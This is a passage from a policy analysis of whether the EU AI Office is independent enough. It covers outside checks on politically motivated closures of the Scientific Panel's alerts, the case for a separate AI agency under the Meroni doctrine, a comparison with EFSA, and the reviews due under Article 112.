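The panel has produced even less that anyone could have altered, and there is no public evidence that its appointment was delayed to avoid alerts. The blunt warnings that members gave Virkkunen in October went against the interests of the leading AI companies but not against the Commission's policy, since Virkkunen had called loss of control a serious risk six weeks earlier. The meeting is therefore decent evidence of independence from industry but poor evidence of independence from the Commission.

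Members could also face pressure to overstate risks, mostly from the people around them. Some work for organisations that raise money to study catastrophic risks, and saying that a risk is small could disappoint their colleagues and funders. The panel has 60 members from many fields, so it should be harder to push in one direction than a small team in the Office, provided the sceptics take part in the drafting.

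The code of practice may already have influenced what the panel will study. In November, members discussed subjects for their first work, including the four risks listed in the final code: cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Advice on these will be useful because companies have to test for them. The agenda also covered "other social risks", so members could still take up discrimination, but it no longer has its own heading, as it did in the second draft of the code. If the panel never studies discrimination, the companies' lobbying in early 2025 may be part of the reason, even though nobody will have suppressed a finding.

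## What outside checks exist, and would a separate agency be more independent?

If political pressure distorts the AI Office's work, it will probably do so quietly, so outside checks need to be able to notice it. If the Office closed a qualified alert for political reasons, several bodies could look into the closure once they knew about it, but no rule guarantees that any of them would hear of it.

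### Who could find out

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel | Could it detect a politically motivated closure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Board | Measures against providers, before the Office launches them; reports on the panel's requests for documents | Nothing | Only if someone mentioned the alert |
| Parliament's working group on the Act | What officials tell it | Nothing | Only after a leak or a hint |
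| European Ombudsman | The Commission's files, including most confidential ones | Access to files and testimony, but no change to a decision | Quite possibly, after a complaint |
| Court of Justice | Evidence from the parties, and documents it orders them to produce | Annulment of a decision | Yes, but the case would probably never reach it |
| Access-to-documents rules | Documents that no exception covers | A reasoned answer, which a court can review | They might reveal the alert, but rarely the motive |
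| Whistleblowing | Whatever an insider knows | Nothing | Yes, if the insider speaks |

The AI Board has the most regular contact with the Office but little power over it. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the Board, which can only advise and coordinate, with the European Data Protection Board, which can issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities.

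The AI Board now hears from the panel directly. On 18 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Board about the panel's role, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). If he attends regularly, a national representative could ask him how many alerts the panel has sent and what happened to them, though confidentiality might limit his answer. The Board also endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years, long enough to pursue a difficult question. But governments have their own interests, and one that wanted to protect a national developer might welcome the confidentiality.

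The European Parliament's working group has met since October 2024 and reports to the committees responsible for the Act. In February 2026 Sioli presented the Digital Omnibus to its members and discussed it with them. The group cannot force her to hand over a file. Parliament as a whole can set up a committee of inquiry, but the Commission can refuse it documents on grounds of secrecy. Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be a disproportionate response to one closed alert.

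The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has better access to evidence. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, and the Commission must then generally let the Ombudsman inspect its files and question its officials. The Ombudsman would probably not review the Office's scientific judgments, but could publish a critical finding if the files contained a request to close a case because of trade talks. Such findings don't bind the Commission. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent legislative proposals, including an earlier simplification law, but she could not block them.

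The EU's courts can annul a decision for "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Closing one of the panel's alerts for political reasons would fit that definition. But the panel would struggle to bring a case because it has no legal personality, and its members would struggle to show that the closure affected their own legal position. A member state or Parliament could sue more easily, though the Commission would argue that closing an alert has no legal effects and that the Act never obliged it to do more.

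A provider, by contrast, can easily challenge an order or a fine, so court review mostly restrains officials who are too strict.

Under the EU's access-to-documents rules, any citizen or resident can ask for an alert or the note closing it. The Commission can refuse in order to protect international relations, investigations or commercial interests. Novelli and colleagues think the commercial exception lacks clear limits and want it read more narrowly for the AI Office. Even a refusal often confirms that a document exists.

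Motives are harder to find in documents. In 2022 a New York Times journalist asked for the text messages that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged with the head of Pfizer about vaccines. Three years later the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had given no credible explanation for failing to produce them.

The Office's confidential whistleblower channel takes reports about providers, and the Office itself receives them, so the channel doesn't act as a check on the Office. An official who saw a case closed for political reasons would have to rely on the Staff Regulations, which protect officials who report serious misconduct to their institution or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If neither acts in time, the official can go to the Ombudsman or the president of Parliament without losing that protection. But an honest disagreement about evidence isn't misconduct,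 so the official would need fairly clear signs of a political motive. Members of the Scientific Panel aren't officials, so these protections weren't written for them.

If a case were closed for political reasons, the public would probably be most likely to find out through a complaint to the Ombudsman from a panel member or an official. That depends on one person being willing to take a risk.

### The independent office that Parliament wanted

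Parliament wanted a different arrangement when it negotiated the Act. In early 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the MEPs leading its work on it, proposed an AI Office that was almost an EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. That June Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the position, describes the Office as an independent body in Brussels, accountable to Parliament and the Council.

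That body would have been much weaker than the present AI Office. It would have advised national authorities, mediated between them and coordinated their joint investigations, but the authorities would have done the enforcement. It also would not have been independent of governments. Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains that member states would have controlled it through a management board that also included the Commission and three other EU bodies.

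Conservative MEPs and member states had resisted earlier ideas for an AI enforcement agency, as Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* noted at the time.

By late 2023 negotiators were planning a central supervisor for general-purpose models, a bigger role than the one Parliament had described. In a note of 28 November, the Council's presidency proposed putting the AI Office inside the Commission, arguing that this "would ensure the most effective use of resources", and having the Board give opinions on qualified alerts. Lawmakers reached a deal on the Act the following month.

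Speed was probably another reason, although the note doesn't mention it. Greens/EFA's *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022) had accepted a similar argument about the EU's platform laws. It said the Commission might be a justifiable choice in the short term because a new institution takes time to create and test.

Some governments may also have expected more influence over a Commission department than over an agency. In February 2024 the French economy ministry said that France intended to be "very closely involved" in the Office's work because it was a service and not an agency (Agence Europe, *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). But governments questioned the plan to hire about 100 people with money from a reshuffled EU programme, according to minutes described in Kroet (2024), *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office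 raises eyebrows in capitals*.

### The case for an agency

An agency would have its own director and budget, and its staff could finish a report without sending it up to a commissioner. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, argued in September 2025 that the Commission was unlikely to be an effective market watchdog because it also used trade and defence policy to pursue geopolitical aims. Bruegel (2026) added that a political Commission might be too lenient, or might penalise foreign companies unfairly, believing this would make Europe less dependent on their technology.

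The Digital Services Act has the same gap as the AI Act. It requires the national authorities that enforce it to have "complete independence" but sets no similar requirement for the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

Two recent plans would have one body enforce several digital laws. Zenner and the technology analyst Maria Koomen proposed a Digital Enforcement Agency in 2026. In Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), Koomen said that more than 300 bodies share the enforcement of the AI Act and the two main platform laws, many without enough staff, expertise or independence. MLex's *EU lawmaker calls for 'independent European Competition Authority'* (2026) describes a draft Parliament report that would move competition and digital enforcement out of the Commission to prevent political interference.

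Koomen's point about fragmentation is a good one for AI systems, but it doesn't apply to general-purpose models, which already have a single supervisor. For models, the case for an agency depends almost entirely on whether it would be more independent of the commissioners.

### The Meroni doctrine and other objections

The main legal obstacle to a separate agency is the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 court ruling. Simoncini (2025) explains that, under this ruling, an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to court review and the institution's own supervision. It may not delegate discretion so wide that using it amounts to making economic policy. In a later case, *Romano*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out giving agencies regulatory powers.

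The Court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it allowed ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions for such a ban. Chamon notes in *EU agencies* that the founding treaties neither provided for agencies nor excluded them, so lawyers still look to a 1958 ruling for answers.

An agency could test Heron, the invented model that could take over the software of power grids, and report that it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, because this is technical work. Deciding whether to take Heron off the market means weighing that danger against the interests of everyone who uses it, and a court might well reserve that decision for the Commission. The power to fine is probably easier to delegate, since ESMA already fines credit-rating agencies.

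It is less clear whether an agency could classify models. Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* treats managing systemic risk under the AI Act as partly political, which suggests that an agency would need narrow criteria before it could designate models. Bruegel thinks an agency with clearly defined technical tasks would need no treaty change. For the platform laws, it suggests that the Commission could keep the power to decide which companies the strictest rules cover. The same arrangement could work for AI, with the Commission deciding which models pose systemic risk.

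Although Bruegel is very worried about political enforcement, it favours an independent authority only for the Digital Services Act and not, at present, for the AI Act. *How can political European Commission be effective digital watchdog* cites the legal hurdles and the loss of expertise that the Commission needs while legislation is still changing quickly. The concern about expertise is weaker if the agency only assesses models, because it could still advise the Commission.

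A new agency would also take years to build. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and the authority is due to start supervising financial firms directly in 2028. An AI agency would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office, probably on the same EU pay scales.

A separate agency could also come under outside influence. National governments would want seats on its board and might compete to host it. Its staff would deal with the same few dozen companies for years and could become as close to them as the AI Office's staff might. Novelli and colleagues warn that an agency could become isolated, or define its remit narrowly to limit its workload. They also cite research showing that EU agencies tend to stay close to their "parent" department in the Commission. If an AI agency did the same with DG CNECT, it would be less independent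 in practice than in law. They think the most robust design is a hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies.

### How the EU does it for food

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is one such hybrid. Parliament and the Council created it in 2002, after the "mad cow" crisis damaged trust in official assurances about food. EFSA assesses risks, and the Commission and member states decide what to do about them. The table compares its work on products that need approval, such as pesticides and genetically modified crops, with the AI Act's rules on models.

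| | Food safety | General-purpose AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the risk | EFSA, with its own legal personality, director and budget | The AI Office, with advice from the panel |
| Who appoints the outside experts | EFSA's management board | The Commission |
| Who can start an assessment | The Commission, Parliament, member states or EFSA itself | The AI Office; panel members can also start their own work |
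| What the public sees | Opinions as soon as the experts adopt them, including minority views | The panel's opinions, with exceptions that include the EU's "strategic interests" |
| Who makes the decision | The Commission, usually after member states have voted | The Commission |
| What happens in the meantime | A new product stays off the market | The model can be on sale |

Separating scientific assessment from the final decision can keep findings public even when politics delays the decision, as happened with a genetically modified maize called 1507. EFSA published a favourable opinion in 2005, but several governments opposed the crop and the Commission delayed its decision. In 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. If a similar agency had assessed Heron, the Commission could still have decided to do nothing, but the test results would already have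 been public, apart from any dangerous details.

The maize case reached court because the company that developed the crop was waiting for permission to sell it. AI model providers don't need permission to sell their models, so a slow assessment would usually suit them, and nobody would have the same reason to sue over a delay. An AI agency modelled on EFSA would therefore need strict deadlines as well as independence.

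In 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to take a senior job at a research institute that food companies fund. The same year, the EU's Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other agencies did not manage conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA has since tightened its rules, but its history suggests that making an agency separate from the Commission does little by itself to limit companies' influence.

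Still, an agency that only assessed models would avoid most of the Meroni problem, because the Commission would keep the final decision. It would also protect findings during assessment, when they are easiest to soften. The main drawback is that it would divide a small workforce. If the Office's evaluators moved to an agency, the Office's lawyers would have to build cases on another organisation's evidence, and the Commission would still need some specialists who understood that evidence.

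### Smaller reforms

The Commission could separate some of these jobs without creating an agency. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, recommends separate Commission teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. The Commission could move the AI Office's two supervisory units out from under the director who also promotes AI. This would require little beyond some coordination, but the units and that director would still answer to Virkkunen. A more ambitious version of CERRE's plan would split the Commission into a geopolitical executive, a regulator and an agency for the internal market.

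Public debate has mostly been about agencies and staff numbers, and changes to the alert procedure have no obvious sponsor. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) offers a useful precedent. If the Office investigates a chatbot and finds no breach, it must issue a decision closing the case and publish the decision's main content. It has no such duty when it closes an alert about the model behind the chatbot.

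Publishing the date and outcome of every alert, with short reasons for any closure, would let outsiders look for patterns, such as a run of closures during trade talks. The panel would also learn what evidence had been missing. But publishing a mistaken alert could damage a company, and attackers might use the reasons to find a weakness. Delaying publication by a few months and redacting some details would reduce both problems.

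Novelli and colleagues make a related suggestion, that the Commission disclose what the AI Office contributed to its legal acts. Similar disclosure for enforcement decisions could show where a decision departed from the specialists' advice. Officials might then write less candidly, so publishing final assessments would make more sense than publishing every draft.

The panel would depend less on the Office's questions if it had its own secretariat and its members were paid for work they start themselves. This would cost about €900,000 a year, or about 2% of the €46.5 million that Transformer gives as the Office's budget. The estimate assumes ten paid days a year for each of the 60 members at €500 a day (€300,000), and five staff at €120,000 each (€600,000).

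A separate secretariat might find it harder to get confidential documents from the Office, and the chair would have to turn down weak projects. But the Commission could make both changes largely by amending its implementing regulation, with member states' approval and without reopening the Act. These reforms don't seem to have a prominent sponsor either. Novelli and colleagues question whether the panel and the Advisory Forum need to be separate. Merging them would simplify the structure but could give company representatives a say in scientific warnings about their own products.

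Protected funding has more support. The European Parliament called for adequate resources in its position on the Omnibus, and the final law includes a clause on resources. A supervisory fee on model providers, like the one the largest platforms pay, would go further because DG CNECT couldn't spend the money on promoting AI. Companies would probably contest the fee. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission could avoid that mistake, and a compulsory fee set by law would give companies little influence over the Office.

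### The reviews due from 2028

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether the Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it or increase its resources. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must also report on the "possible need for a Union agency". By 2 August 2031, it must assess how enforcement has worked and, if the findings justify it, propose changes, which could include an agency. The Omnibus left these dates unchanged.

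The Commission will write all three reports, so it will judge whether to give up some of its own power. It must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council, the Board and "other relevant bodies", which gives the panel a chance to describe how the Office has treated it. Under Article 112, the Commission must publish the 2029 report but need only report its 2028 evaluation of the Office to Parliament and the Council.

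A separate AI agency may be many years away. The 2029 report is due soon after the next European elections and shortly before a new Commission takes over. If the report came with a proposal for an agency, and the agency took as long to set up as the anti-money-laundering authority, it would start supervising models in about 2036.
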